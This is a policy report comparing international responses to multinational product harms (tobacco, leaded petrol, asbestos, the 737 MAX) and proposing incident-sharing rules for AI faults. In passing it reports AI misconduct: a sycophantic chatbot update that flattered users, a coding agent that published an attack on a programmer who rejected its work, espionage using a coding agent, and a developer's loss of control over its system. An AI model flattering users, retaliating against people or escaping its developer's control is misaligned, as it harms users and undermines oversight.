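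The lack of a treaty after the two other cases is only weak evidence against the view that spillover matters, because treaties are rare. Suppose a serious AI harm leads to a binding agreement within a year 1% of the time if spillover makes no difference, and 5% of the time if it matters. These numbers are invented, but they give spillover a large effect, since it makes an agreement five times as likely. The chance of no agreement after two spillovers is then 98% on the first view (0.99 × 0.99) and 90% on the second (0.95 × 0.95). Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would lower the probability of the second only from 50% to 48%.

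Even that small shift assumes that a year has passed and that both cases were spillovers. The rise in attacks began in September, and governments have had less time since then than they took to negotiate the European Convention on Human Rights, even though most of them wanted it. The political climate of 2026 may also have made an agreement less likely for either kind of harm. If the American government would have refused any treaty that bound its AI companies, the result would have been the same whether or not the harm crossed borders.

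Smaller steps would be more informative, because governments take them more often. Researchers could compare how many governments ask a provider's home state for help after each kind of harm, and whether they offer anything in return. The Fable withdrawal is a suggestive case. Britain and the EU both appealed to the American government within days, although the withdrawal affected them only because they relied on the model. After the autumn attacks, however, officials mostly told organisations at home to improve their security. In both cases, governments turned to whoever could fix the problem, which was the American government in June and their own hospitals, companies and ministries in the autumn.

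## Have other products that harmed many countries at once led to treaties?

The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show whether common-mode harm leads to treaties, since negotiating one usually takes years. Cigarettes, leaded petrol, asbestos and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner have longer records. All four killed people in many countries, mostly through those countries' own use of the product. Governments made a nearly worldwide treaty about tobacco, but got rid of leaded petrol largely without one. For about twenty years they have tried and failed to add the most widely used type of asbestos to a treaty's list of hazardous chemicals. They grounded the 737 MAX one country at a time.

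### Tobacco

Governments negotiated a treaty on tobacco, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, through the World Health Organization (WHO). They adopted it on 21 May 2003, and it came into force on 27 February 2005. According to WHO, it was the first treaty negotiated under the organization, and 180 countries have ratified it. Governments agreed to it even though tobacco looks like common-mode harm with a local remedy. Smoking in one country doesn't damage lungs in another, and each country can tax cigarettes, ban advertising and keep smoke out of offices without asking its neighbours.

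In *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Taylor and Bettcher set out the cross-border case for a tobacco treaty in 2000, when tobacco was killing about four million people a year. They argue that no country could still control tobacco by itself, though they accept that public health was traditionally a national concern and that preventing diseases such as lung cancer seemed mostly a private matter, because the risk depends on how people choose to live. Smugglers were moving an estimated 355 billion cigarettes a year to avoid taxes, equal to a third of the world export market. Satellite television and sponsored sports events spread advertising around the world. A handful of American, British and Japanese companies dominated the market outside China, and trade agreements had made it easier for them to sell in poorer countries.

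The philosopher Roger Scruton disagreed. In *WHO, What and Why?* (2000), he argued that rules on tobacco should come from the elected government of the people who have to obey them, because only that government can weigh all their interests. He thought WHO should concentrate on infectious diseases, such as malaria and tuberculosis. Scruton did not mention that a cigarette company was paying him. According to SourceWatch's *Roger Scruton*, The Guardian revealed in 2002 that Japan Tobacco had been sending him monthly payments to write and place articles against tobacco control. The payments are a good reason to check his facts, but they don't refute his argument, which is the usual one for leaving local remedies to each country.

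The treaty's wording gives some support to both sides. Most of the duties in the text that WHO (2003) put to its member states are ones a country could carry out alone. Each member must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet within three years. It must also protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public transport, and stop shops from selling to minors. Members have five years to ban tobacco advertising, or restrict it if their constitutions don't allow a ban.

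The cross-border duties are fewer. A country that bans advertising at home must also ban advertising that its companies send abroad, as far as its laws and technology allow. Cigarette packets must carry a mark showing where they may be sold, and customs and tax authorities must share information about smuggling.

Smuggling and foreign advertising are an unusual kind of spillover because they weaken a country's own measures against smoking rather than damaging the lungs of people who don't smoke. A high tax is less effective when people can buy cheap smuggled cigarettes, and a ban on advertising is less effective when televised football shows cigarette logos.

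If those problems had been the main reason for the treaty, governments would probably have dealt with them first and most firmly. Instead, they left the detailed rules on smuggling to a separate protocol, which they adopted in 2012. Fewer than half as many countries have joined the protocol as joined the original treaty, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the protocol requires more of its members, including a system for tracking packets.

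Part of the explanation may be that health ministries wanted help against the tobacco industry in their own countries. The treaty requires members to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, and its preamble warns of efforts to "undermine or subvert" tobacco control. A health minister who wants larger warnings can tell a reluctant finance minister that the country has already promised them. This is close to Moravcsik's explanation of human rights treaties, in which a government uses a promise to foreigners to win an argument at home. Taylor and Bettcher expected the negotiations to change national policies even before governments agreed on a text.

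Countries also had reason to share evidence. Tobacco in Australia's *Background to the FCTC* points out that countries differed in how much people smoked and what they smoked, but the damage was severe everywhere and the same globalised industry was driving it. A study of what cigarettes do to people, or how companies market them, is therefore useful in every country.

Joining also required fairly little of governments. On taxes, for example, members keep the right to set their own rates, and the treaty only lists measures they "may include" in their policies. Japan, whose government owned a large share of Japan Tobacco, successfully pushed for this sort of optional wording. The United States, home of Philip Morris, signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it. The 180 ratifications are good evidence that governments saw tobacco as a common problem, but weaker evidence that they were willing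 to give up much to address it.

Scruton's publisher warned in 2000 that similar controls on alcohol, sweets, coffee and fatty food would probably follow. Governments have not made comparable treaties about any of them, and a BMJ blog says the tobacco treaty "continues to stand alone". Sugar and alcohol also harm people in nearly every country, and large multinationals sell both, so widespread harm and multinational sellers can't be enough to produce a treaty.

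### Leaded petrol

Drivers began using leaded petrol in 1922. The lead made engines run better, but it came out of the exhaust and contaminated air, soil, water and crops. Children who took in too much of it suffered brain damage, and adults had more heart disease and strokes. Doctors first warned about leaded petrol almost a century before the last country stopped selling it.

Leaded petrol did most of its harm near traffic, so a country that switched to unleaded mainly protected its own people. Many countries switched without waiting for others. The United States, China and India had all stopped using leaded petrol by 2002 (Kannampilly, 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*). Carmakers also had a reason to want unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases.

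That left 117 countries still using leaded petrol, many of them poor. At a summit in Johannesburg in 2002, governments, oil companies and campaign groups set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted since. The partnership gave countries technical advice and invested in refinery upgrades, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub. UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* records that it helped 86 countries switch to unleaded petrol. Sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006, and Algeria was the last country to do so, in July 2021.

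UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents over 1.2 million early deaths a year, including those of 125,000 children. UNEP commissioned the study behind this estimate while running the campaign against leaded petrol, so an independent estimate would be useful. But even if the true number is much lower, ending leaded petrol would still be one of the largest gains in public health from removing a single product.

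This did not require a worldwide treaty. In the ten-state example, the countries that switched early had a local remedy worth paying for. Most of the others presumably had one too, but lacked the money or expertise to use it, and promising to switch would not have upgraded their refineries. A country without refineries depends on what foreign ones sell, which gives neighbours a reason to switch together.

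Some lead did drift across borders, and governments made a binding rule to limit it. In 1998 a group of mostly European countries, along with the United States and Canada, agreed to add a protocol on heavy metals to an existing treaty on long-range air pollution. The protocol limited lead in petrol to trace amounts. By the time it came into force at the end of 2003, the European Union had already ended most sales of leaded petrol, so the protocol probably confirmed a change that national and EU law had made.

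UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* treats the end of leaded petrol as a success for international cooperation. It was, but the cooperation was mainly practical help, and the partnership took 19 years. The treaty that protects the ozone layer worked faster. Taylor and Bettcher report that world consumption of CFCs, the gases that damage the layer, fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 in 1996. But CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer for everyone, so each government had a reason to want promises from the rest, whereas a government that cleaned up its own petrol could protect most of its people whatever other countries did.

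### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of mineral fibres widely used in roofs, pipes and brakes because they resist heat and wear. People who breathe in the fibres can develop cancer decades later. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to exposure at work, based on estimates for 2016. More than 50 WHO member states have banned asbestos. The main type still in use is *chrysotile*, or white asbestos.

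Asbestos, too, is mostly a common-mode harm. Builders in India breathe it because Indian firms use it, and a country can ban it on its own, as others have. An older treaty, the International Labour Organization's Asbestos Convention of 1986, requires its members to protect workers from asbestos and prohibits blue asbestos, with some exceptions. Only a few dozen countries have ratified it, and it doesn't ban chrysotile.

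The longer dispute concerns the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals that has 167 members. Its main tool is *prior informed consent*. When the members add a chemical to the treaty's list, known as Annex III, each country decides whether to accept imports, and exporting countries must ensure their companies respect that decision. Members also exchange information about the chemical's dangers. The list now covers 56 chemicals.

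The Rotterdam Convention is relevant to the larger question because it binds exporting countries over harm that importing countries suffer mostly through their own use of the chemicals. Some of the chemicals also drift or wash into neighbouring countries, but exporters must respect an import decision whether or not that happens. The convention makes a country's own controls easier to use. Its government can learn what other countries have found, even if it can't afford its own toxicologists, and can expect exporting countries to help keep out the chemicals it refuses.

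A listing is therefore much less than a ban. A draft report of the 2025 conference records delegates making this point about many different chemicals (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). Even so, the members have never listed chrysotile. They have agreed since 2006 that it meets all the criteria, but listing requires consensus, so one country can block it.

The objectors have changed over the years. In 2006 they included Canada, Russia, India, Iran and Peru. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada, once a major exporter, later reversed its position and banned asbestos in 2018. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* lists the objectors at another meeting as Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria.

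The most recent attempt to list chrysotile came in Geneva on 7 May 2025. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) lists 33 countries and the EU as supporters, now including Iran. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan said it was important to their economies. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. The scientific objection is hard to take seriously, since WHO classes every form of asbestos as a cause of cancer. *Summary report, 28 April* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025) counts six opponents, under 4% of the members. The conference postponed the question to its next meeting, in Panama City in April 2027.

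Although the list bans nothing, exporters fight hard over it because they fear that buyers will treat a listed product as dangerous. In the debate about a weedkiller, some delegates said that listing leads in practice to tighter commercial controls and higher costs for farmers. Another delegate replied that a study had found no conclusive evidence that listing affects pesticide prices or trade. The absence of a listing can also help sellers. Allan and colleagues report that, according to the campaign group Solidar Suisse and some unions, the asbestos lobby argues that chrysotile can be used safely because it isn't listed.

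In 2023 some members tried to get around the objectors by proposing a second list for chemicals that a few countries had blocked. The consent procedure for these chemicals would have applied only among countries that ratified the change, so willing countries could have gone ahead without Russia or Kazakhstan. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed.

Such deadlocks can end. At the same conference in 2025, the members listed a form of the pesticide fenthion after ten years of argument. African farmers had used it against the quelea, a small bird that eats crops in huge flocks, and a few governments had worried about having no alternative. One experienced observer wondered whether technical help with other methods had changed their minds. If so, fenthion resembles leaded petrol, where help with alternatives also mattered. It would be harder to persuade a country that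 mines asbestos this way, because a substitute would not help the miners.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS that could push the nose down to prevent a stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in each crash a faulty reading made it push the nose down when the aircraft was not stalling.

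The fault was in the design, so every 737 MAX had it. A country could protect passengers at home by grounding its airlines' 737 MAXs and keeping foreign ones out, but this would not protect its citizens on flights between other countries. The Ethiopian flight was bound for Nairobi, and Kenyans were the largest group among the dead. Kenya could have stopped that flight by closing its airspace to the 737 MAX, but it could not have protected a Kenyan flying on one from Jakarta to Singapore. Most of the harm was common-mode, with some spillover through international travel.

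The United States, the aircraft's home state, made the first attempt at a remedy. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do if the nose kept pitching down, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The aircraft stayed in service. Other regulators normally followed the FAA on American designs, and most did so again.

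Countries that had kept the Boeing 737 MAX flying after its first crash grounded it after the second. China and Indonesia did so on 11 March 2019, Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU on 12 March, and Canada on the morning of 13 March. The United States followed later that day, one of the last countries with a large fleet to act. Nearly 400 aircraft were out of service within three days of the second crash.

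Governments already had an aviation treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which now has 193 members. They made it because aircraft cross borders. Unless countries agreed on minimum safety standards and accepted one another's certificates, an airline might need separate approval for its aircraft in every country it served. The treaty made it easier for regulators to rely on the FAA, but each country could still act on its own when it no longer trusted the aircraft.

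Regulators worked together again on the investigation, through the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA set up and which started work in spring 2019. Its members were experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The panel reported on 11 October and found that the documents sent to the FAA for approval had never evaluated MCAS as one complete system (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* calls the report a blow to the FAA's long-established position as the leading regulator.

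The home state had therefore invited foreign experts to examine its own mistakes, though no treaty required it to. It had a strong motive, because Boeing couldn't sell the aircraft abroad until foreign regulators were satisfied. One inquiry also produced evidence that all the regulators could use, which is cheaper than each paying for its own when they need the same remedy.

Even with that evidence, regulators made separate decisions about letting the aircraft fly again. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares two sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021 with some requirements of their own. For example, they allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines didn't carry passengers on the aircraft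 again until January 2023. Passenger flights with the same repair resumed at very different times, partly because other regulators no longer relied on the FAA's judgment.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Tobacco | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 4 million a year in 2000 | Over 1.2 million a year avoided by ending it | Over 200,000 a year from exposure at work | 346 in two crashes |
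| Was the harm mostly common-mode? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What crossed borders? | Smuggled cigarettes and advertising | Some lead in the air | Mainly the trade itself | Passengers and aircraft |
| Could states act alone? | Mostly | Yes, if they could afford it | Yes; more than 50 have banned it | Yes, within days |
| What did they agree? | A treaty with 180 members, later a protocol on smuggling | A partnership, and a regional limit on lead | A 1986 treaty on workers' safety; no listing of chrysotile | A joint review, under an existing aviation treaty |
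| Likely reason | Help against smuggling and the industry, with much optional wording | Poorer countries needed help more than promises | Producers could block a decision that needed consensus | Regulators could ground the aircraft themselves but wanted common evidence |

The number of deaths doesn't reliably predict how governments responded. Workplace exposure to asbestos kills about as many people every 15 hours as the two crashes did together. Regulators grounded an airliner within three days, but the members of the Rotterdam Convention couldn't agree to tell one another about shipments of chrysotile asbestos. An air crash kills identifiable people at a known moment, whereas a builder who breathes asbestos may fall ill thirty years later, when nobody can tell which roof the fibres came from.

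The voting rules probably mattered more. Countries that profit from a harmful product had reasons to resist in both cases, but the tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications to come into force, so the United States could stay out without stopping anyone else. Listing chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention requires consensus, so any member that sells it can block the listing.

Harm that crossed borders had a less consistent effect. All four products caused some, but it was never the main damage. It helps explain the limit on lead in petrol and the Chicago Convention. But the tobacco protocol on smuggling has fewer members than the treaty on smoking within each country. We would expect the opposite if governments made treaties only about harm that crosses borders.

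The four cases in this table were chosen by hand rather than sampled. People remember these products because so many people died or because the negotiations were famous, and another writer might have picked thalidomide or the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. A fairer test would list every product that several countries restricted over, say, fifty years, and count how many led to treaties. Most would probably be toys, foods and medicines that national authorities dealt with quietly, so the share that led to treaties is likely to be far lower than in this table. The cases also differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of the voting rules from that of the industries involved.

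### Where AI is different

Tobacco and asbestos harm people even when they work as intended, and no change to a cigarette will make it safe. When a hosted model is faulty, a version that works better usually exists, and the provider can often restore it for everyone within days, whereas Boeing needed twenty months to get the first regulator to approve its repair of the 737 MAX.

Some AI harms are more like those of tobacco, though. A chatbot that flatters people may keep them coming back, in which case the provider profits from what hurts them. OpenAI quickly withdrew a sycophantic update that had become an embarrassment, but a milder version that users enjoyed and journalists ignored might stay in place for years. Health ministries could then want the kind of support the tobacco treaty gave them against an industry with more money and better lawyers.

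Frequent updates to AI models make aviation's approval system hard to copy. Regulators certify a fixed aircraft design, and Boeing can't make a major change to it without approval. Willison counted five major updates to GPT-4o inside ChatGPT in about a year. At that rate, if a regulator took as long to approve a version as the FAA took over the 737 MAX, the provider would have released eight more by the time it finished. Joint tests would have to be much faster, or cover how the provider checks its updates instead of each update.

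Open-weight models have more in common with asbestos than with leaded petrol. Leaded petrol was easier to get rid of because drivers burned what was left once refineries stopped making it. A ban on new asbestos leaves the old material in walls and roofs, and WHO expects builders to need protection from it for many years. People who have downloaded a model's weights can likewise keep them, and can also make more copies.

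The Rotterdam Convention's consent procedure would not work well for AI models that anyone can download. Asbestos has to be shipped, so the exporting country knows which firms to instruct, and customs officers in the importing country can inspect the cargo. Downloading a model from a public website involves no shipping firm or customs check. To give host states a similar say, a treaty would have to require the home state to notify them about a model and consider their responses before the provider published the weights.

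## What joint action is possible when one failure hits many countries?

The 27 members of the European Union already have a common procedure in consumer law for dealing with a company that harms people in several of them at once. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) sets out how their national consumer authorities must work together.

The regulation separates two patterns of harm. An *intra-Union infringement* is a breach of EU consumer law that harms people in one member state when the breach took place in another, or when the company, its assets or the evidence are in another. If a firm in Ireland cheats customers in Poland, Polish officials may need Irish ones to stop it. A *widespread infringement* includes cases in which one trader uses the same unlawful practice to harm the same consumer interest in at least three member states at the same time. This part of the definition doesn't depend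 on where the practice began, and it comes close to describing common-mode harm.

EU law doesn't exactly match the test of countries A and B. It classifies infringements by where the firm and its victims are, regardless of whether the victims' country could have stopped the harm by giving up the product. If an Irish company unlawfully sold a chatbot only to Polish users, that would be an intra-Union infringement even though Poland could block the chatbot.

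| | Intra-Union infringement | One trader, same practice, at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Where the victims live | In a different member state from the breach, the company, its assets or the evidence | In at least three member states |
| What authorities do | One asks another for information or enforcement | All the authorities concerned act together |
| Time limits | 30 days for information, normally 6 months for enforcement | One month for first inquiries if most of the EU may be affected; no overall limit |

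An authority that receives a request from abroad must act as if the victims were its own residents. The United States wanted Canada to do much the same about the fumes from the Trail smelter.

### From an alert to a fine

Suppose a company sells chatbot subscriptions in Spain, Poland and Latvia, and falsely advertises that doctors check the chatbot's advice on drugs. That would break the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, one of the 26 laws the procedure covers, according to EUR-Lex's *Cooperation between national authorities on consumer protection laws*.

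The procedure starts with an *alert*. Once Latvia's authority reasonably suspects a breach that may affect people in other countries, it must tell the Commission and the other authorities without delay. It names the company, the product, the practice and the countries that may be affected, as far as it knows them. It can also ask the other authorities to check for similar cases, since a few odd complaints in Riga may match others in Madrid and Warsaw. Consumer groups can send alerts too, if their government or the Commission has given them that right, but the authorities don't have to act on those alerts.

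The authorities then agree to launch a *coordinated action* and choose one of themselves to coordinate it. If they can't agree on a coordinator, the Commission takes that role. The coordinator keeps the others informed and usually deals with the company. When a breach may harm people in at least two-thirds of the member states (18 of the 27), together holding at least two-thirds of the EU's population, the Commission can tell the authorities to look into it within a month. If they find that such a breach may be happening, they must start a coordinated action, which the Commission coordinates.

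During the action, the authorities try to carry out inspections at the same time. They can set out their conclusions in a *common position*, and the company may reply. They can then invite it to make *commitments*. The chatbot company might promise to drop the false claim and refund its subscribers. If the commitments are proportionate and would end the breach, the authorities must accept them, set a deadline and check that the company complies.

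If the company offers too little or misses the deadline, the authorities move to enforcement. They can fine it, order it to stop and, as a last resort, block its website. But each authority can use these powers only in its own country, so even a coordinated action leads to separate national responses on a common timetable. The action closes when the breach has stopped in every country concerned, or when the authorities conclude there was no breach.

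A state can decline to take part for a limited set of reasons:

- Its courts or prosecutors are already dealing with the same company over the same breach, or have finished doing so.
- Its authority had already begun enforcement or taken a decision against the company.
- The breach had little or no effect there.
- The company has already made and kept commitments there.

A government can't decline merely because other countries would do the work anyway. In the ten-state example, where every state would rather let others pay for the investigation, such a rule would keep most of them from leaving. The rule is weaker in practice because the authorities decide by consensus and some lack staff.

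The procedure is also meant only to protect consumers' economic interests, and the laws it covers do not include the AI Act. The authorities could therefore pursue the chatbot company for false advertising, but they might have no case against an honestly advertised chatbot that sometimes recommended the wrong dose.

### Good results with airlines, poor ones with distant traders

The European Commission's *Application of Regulation 2017/2394 on cooperation between national authorities* (2024) evaluates this cooperation. The largest success came after the COVID-19 pandemic grounded most flights. Travellers could not use an estimated 50 million tickets between March and May 2020, and many airlines made them take vouchers instead of refunds. The authorities acted jointly against 16 airlines, and all but one agreed to everything they asked. Joint actions also won commitments from AliExpress, the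 Chinese online marketplace, and changes at five large car-rental companies.

Authorities told the Commission's researchers that companies give in more readily to several countries than to one, which smaller countries especially valued. This fits the earlier argument that ten countries with small markets can together demand a repair that none could get alone. Companies liked having one contact instead of up to 27. But most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and many respondents worked for the authorities. Some of the airlines had also begun to change their practices before the joint action ended.

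By July 2024, the authorities had never imposed coordinated fines. They preferred negotiated promises, which could take months or years to obtain and check while customers kept losing money. Some alerts left out basic facts such as the trader's name, and some authorities received more alerts than they could handle.

Most authorities had trouble with traders that sold to Europeans but had no office in the EU, and some seemed reluctant to pursue them at all. The procedure had more effect on large multinationals. This suggests it could work against OpenAI or Google, which have a great deal of European business to lose. It seems less likely to work against a company like DeepSeek, which told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, or against a small foreign website that makes fake nude pictures.

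### Two days to report, but not yet

The AI Act's definition of a widespread infringement closely follows the one in consumer law but covers breaches of any EU law "protecting the interest of individuals", so the victims need not be customers.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member states where they happened. Providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately.

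Two days is a short deadline by regulatory standards, but a company can roll back a hosted model in about that time. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday, so under a rule like this their report would have been due on Tuesday, about when the company finished restoring the old version. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. A company in OpenAI's position could send a short notice and save a copy of the faulty version before repairing the model, so the rule need not delay a rollback much.

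The Article 73 duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, with another deadline in August 2028. Even if Article 73 kept its original date, it probably has little practical effect so far, because most of the rules on high-risk systems don't apply yet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only gained time.

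Most general chatbots aren't high-risk systems. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But an incident counts as serious because of the harm it has done, so a provider doesn't have to report a fault just because it sees that the fault is about to spread to other countries.

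Like the ban on nudification tools, these duties rest on earlier treaties that European governments made largely to create a single market. The smooth functioning of that market is still one of the consumer regulation's stated aims. Kenya, Brazil and Japan have no comparable treaty with one another. They could copy the EU's procedure, but they would first need a reason to agree to it.

### Which incidents should other countries hear about?

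An agreement to share warnings needs a rule for deciding which incidents deserve one. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

1. **Cause.** AI must have helped to cause the incident, though officials can proceed while the evidence is still weak.
2. **Scope.** Some laws leave out fields such as defence. The proposal leaves out none.
3. **Immediate danger.** Some events are too dangerous to wait for proof of harm. These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system.
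4. **Pattern.** Officials add up related incidents. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for similar ways of using different systems, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** The harm must reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread.** Containing the harm or responding to it requires countries to coordinate.
7. **Permanent damage.** Harm that nobody can undo in one country has consequences for others.
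8. **Near miss.** Nobody suffered severe harm, but the same fault could cause it elsewhere.

An incident that meets the third, fifth or seventh criterion goes straight to an international response, called *escalation*. The sixth can lead to escalation or to an *alert*, which passes on information or offers help. A near miss leads to an alert at most. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

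| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Espionage with Claude Code; Grok's sexual images; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role; Israeli military targeting systems; a Canadian school shooting whose perpetrator OpenAI had flagged without telling the police |

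The criteria worked best for separate events, such as the espionage campaign, in which investigators could trace what the AI had done. But the test was fairly easy, since the researchers picked the incidents themselves and had no independent list of right answers to check theirs against. Two of the five escalations overlap, because the planted disinformation was part of the wider Russian campaign. The researchers also discarded the Israeli case for being military, although their second criterion doesn't exclude any field and they rated the case potentially the most severe of the ten.

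The Grok case was also difficult because the severity scale relies on tangible losses, has no good measure of humiliation or distress, and gives no extra weight to harm done to children. A single image would have scored only 2 or 3. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the images' combined severity. In one passage it was high enough to escalate the case, while in another it stayed below the threshold and the case passed only because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations.

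The sixth criterion has a flaw that matters more for common-mode harm than for harm that crosses borders. Officials first ask whether anyone has confirmed harm in two or more countries. If so, they escalate at once, without reaching a later and much more useful question about whether containing the harm requires action in another country. Almost any fault in a popular chatbot would meet the first test, even one that cost a few users in Spain and Chile ten euros each. If officials asked the later question first, they could leave out faults that each country can deal with alone and keep those that only the provider's home state can stop.

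### An alarm that never stops

Psychological harm among chatbot users shows why counting countries isn't enough. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Patients, families and doctors have reported hospital admissions and deaths. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for the potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Gomez and colleagues report that it found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 and mild potential in about one in 50 to 70. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

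We can't tell from these figures how many people the chatbots have made worse, and the confirmed injuries are known mostly from American news reports and lawsuits. Doctors elsewhere have presumably seen similar cases, but few countries have any system for recording them.

Suppose governments agreed to warn one another whenever chatbot users in at least two countries showed signs of psychosis. The warning would go out every week. Health ministries would learn nothing from the repeated warnings and would probably stop reading them, so they might miss the week when a faulty update doubled the number of cases. If governments dropped the rule, they would get no warning of that increase either.

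Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on abnormal change. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so regulators watch for losses that rise above an agreed tolerance. Governments could do the same with harm from chatbots. They would need common definitions of the harm and regular figures from providers instead of occasional studies. They would also have to agree on how large a rise calls for action.

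A made-up example shows why countries would gain by pooling their figures. A country with 100,000 weekly users would expect about 70 of them to show these signs. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 8 (the square root of 70), so nobody would notice if a bad update raised it by a tenth, to 77. Forty such countries would together expect 2,800 cases, and chance would typically move that total by about 53. The same update would add 280 cases, which would be easy to notice. Real figures would vary more than this, since holidays and frightening news affect many people at once. Pooling would also help identify the cause, because a rise in all forty countries on the day of an update points to the update, while a rise in only one points to something local.

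The provider can already see the combined figures, so the governments' main difficulty would be getting them.

Watching for change has a serious drawback: it treats the present level as normal. Half a million people a week is a lot, and each provider now in effect decides for itself what level to accept. A slow rise could also escape notice, since a number growing by 1% a week would be 68% higher after a year without any single week looking unusual. Governments would need a fixed ceiling as well as a rule about sudden jumps. Acceptable baselines also suit some harms better than others. Gomez and Machado want them for non-consensual deepfakes too, but it is hard to imagine a minister announcing an acceptable weekly number of sexual images of children.

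A useful precedent is DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, which relies on numbers that a firm can check quickly. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes thresholds such as 100,000 clients or two member states affected, a duration of 24 hours, or €100,000 in losses. Firms must also check every month whether smaller incidents with the same apparent cause add up to a major one over six months. They don't have to know who was responsible before they report.

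The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, come closer to a rule about abnormal change. Health officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread abroad and whether it may lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, their country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, even if officials haven't confirmed the cause. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require notification.

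Because two yes answers are enough, a country has to report a serious and unusual outbreak even if it seems unlikely to spread. The same wording would cover a sudden cluster of injuries from one chatbot, including in countries that could block it. But governments accepted this duty for diseases because diseases cross borders, and they may be less willing to accept it for software.

### What a modest agreement could add

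Governments can already block a faulty chatbot in their own countries, and the European Commission can demand its withdrawal across the EU. A further agreement would be worth making only if it helped governments act sooner or on better evidence.

**Notification** could help states act sooner. Providers would report serious faults to a national authority, which would warn the other members. An EU consumer alert is a good template for the warning, which would also need to give the exact version of the AI model. A warning would have achieved little in some recent cases, since OpenAI repaired GPT-4o within days and anyone who used X in early January could see what Grok was doing. A warning would be far more useful for open-weight models, because the provider can't correct the copies and somebody has to tell the clinics that run them. It would also have to list known models derived from the faulty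 one.

Some warnings would have to stay confidential for a while. If a government told fifty others how to get round a model's safeguards, one of them would probably leak the method before the provider had fixed the flaw. Too many warnings would also be a problem, as the European Commission found with consumer alerts.

Home states could also promise to tell other states when they withdraw a model themselves, and why. When the United States cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, it and its allies could not agree on whether a fault was the real cause. Sending a notice with the order would not have delayed it, and hospitals or banks abroad would at least have known whether to expect a short or long interruption. A government with a political motive might give a false reason, but it would then have to defend that reason to its allies.

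**Shared testing** would help most with faults that the provider's staff are unlikely to notice. Testers in Kenya are better placed than staff in California to find out whether a model gives dangerous advice in Swahili, and Tanzania could use their results. Government offices from nine jurisdictions have already begun to test models together without a treaty. A treaty could require members to continue this testing and to make providers in their territory give testers access before release. The access requirement would matter much more, but only if the United States or China agreed to it.

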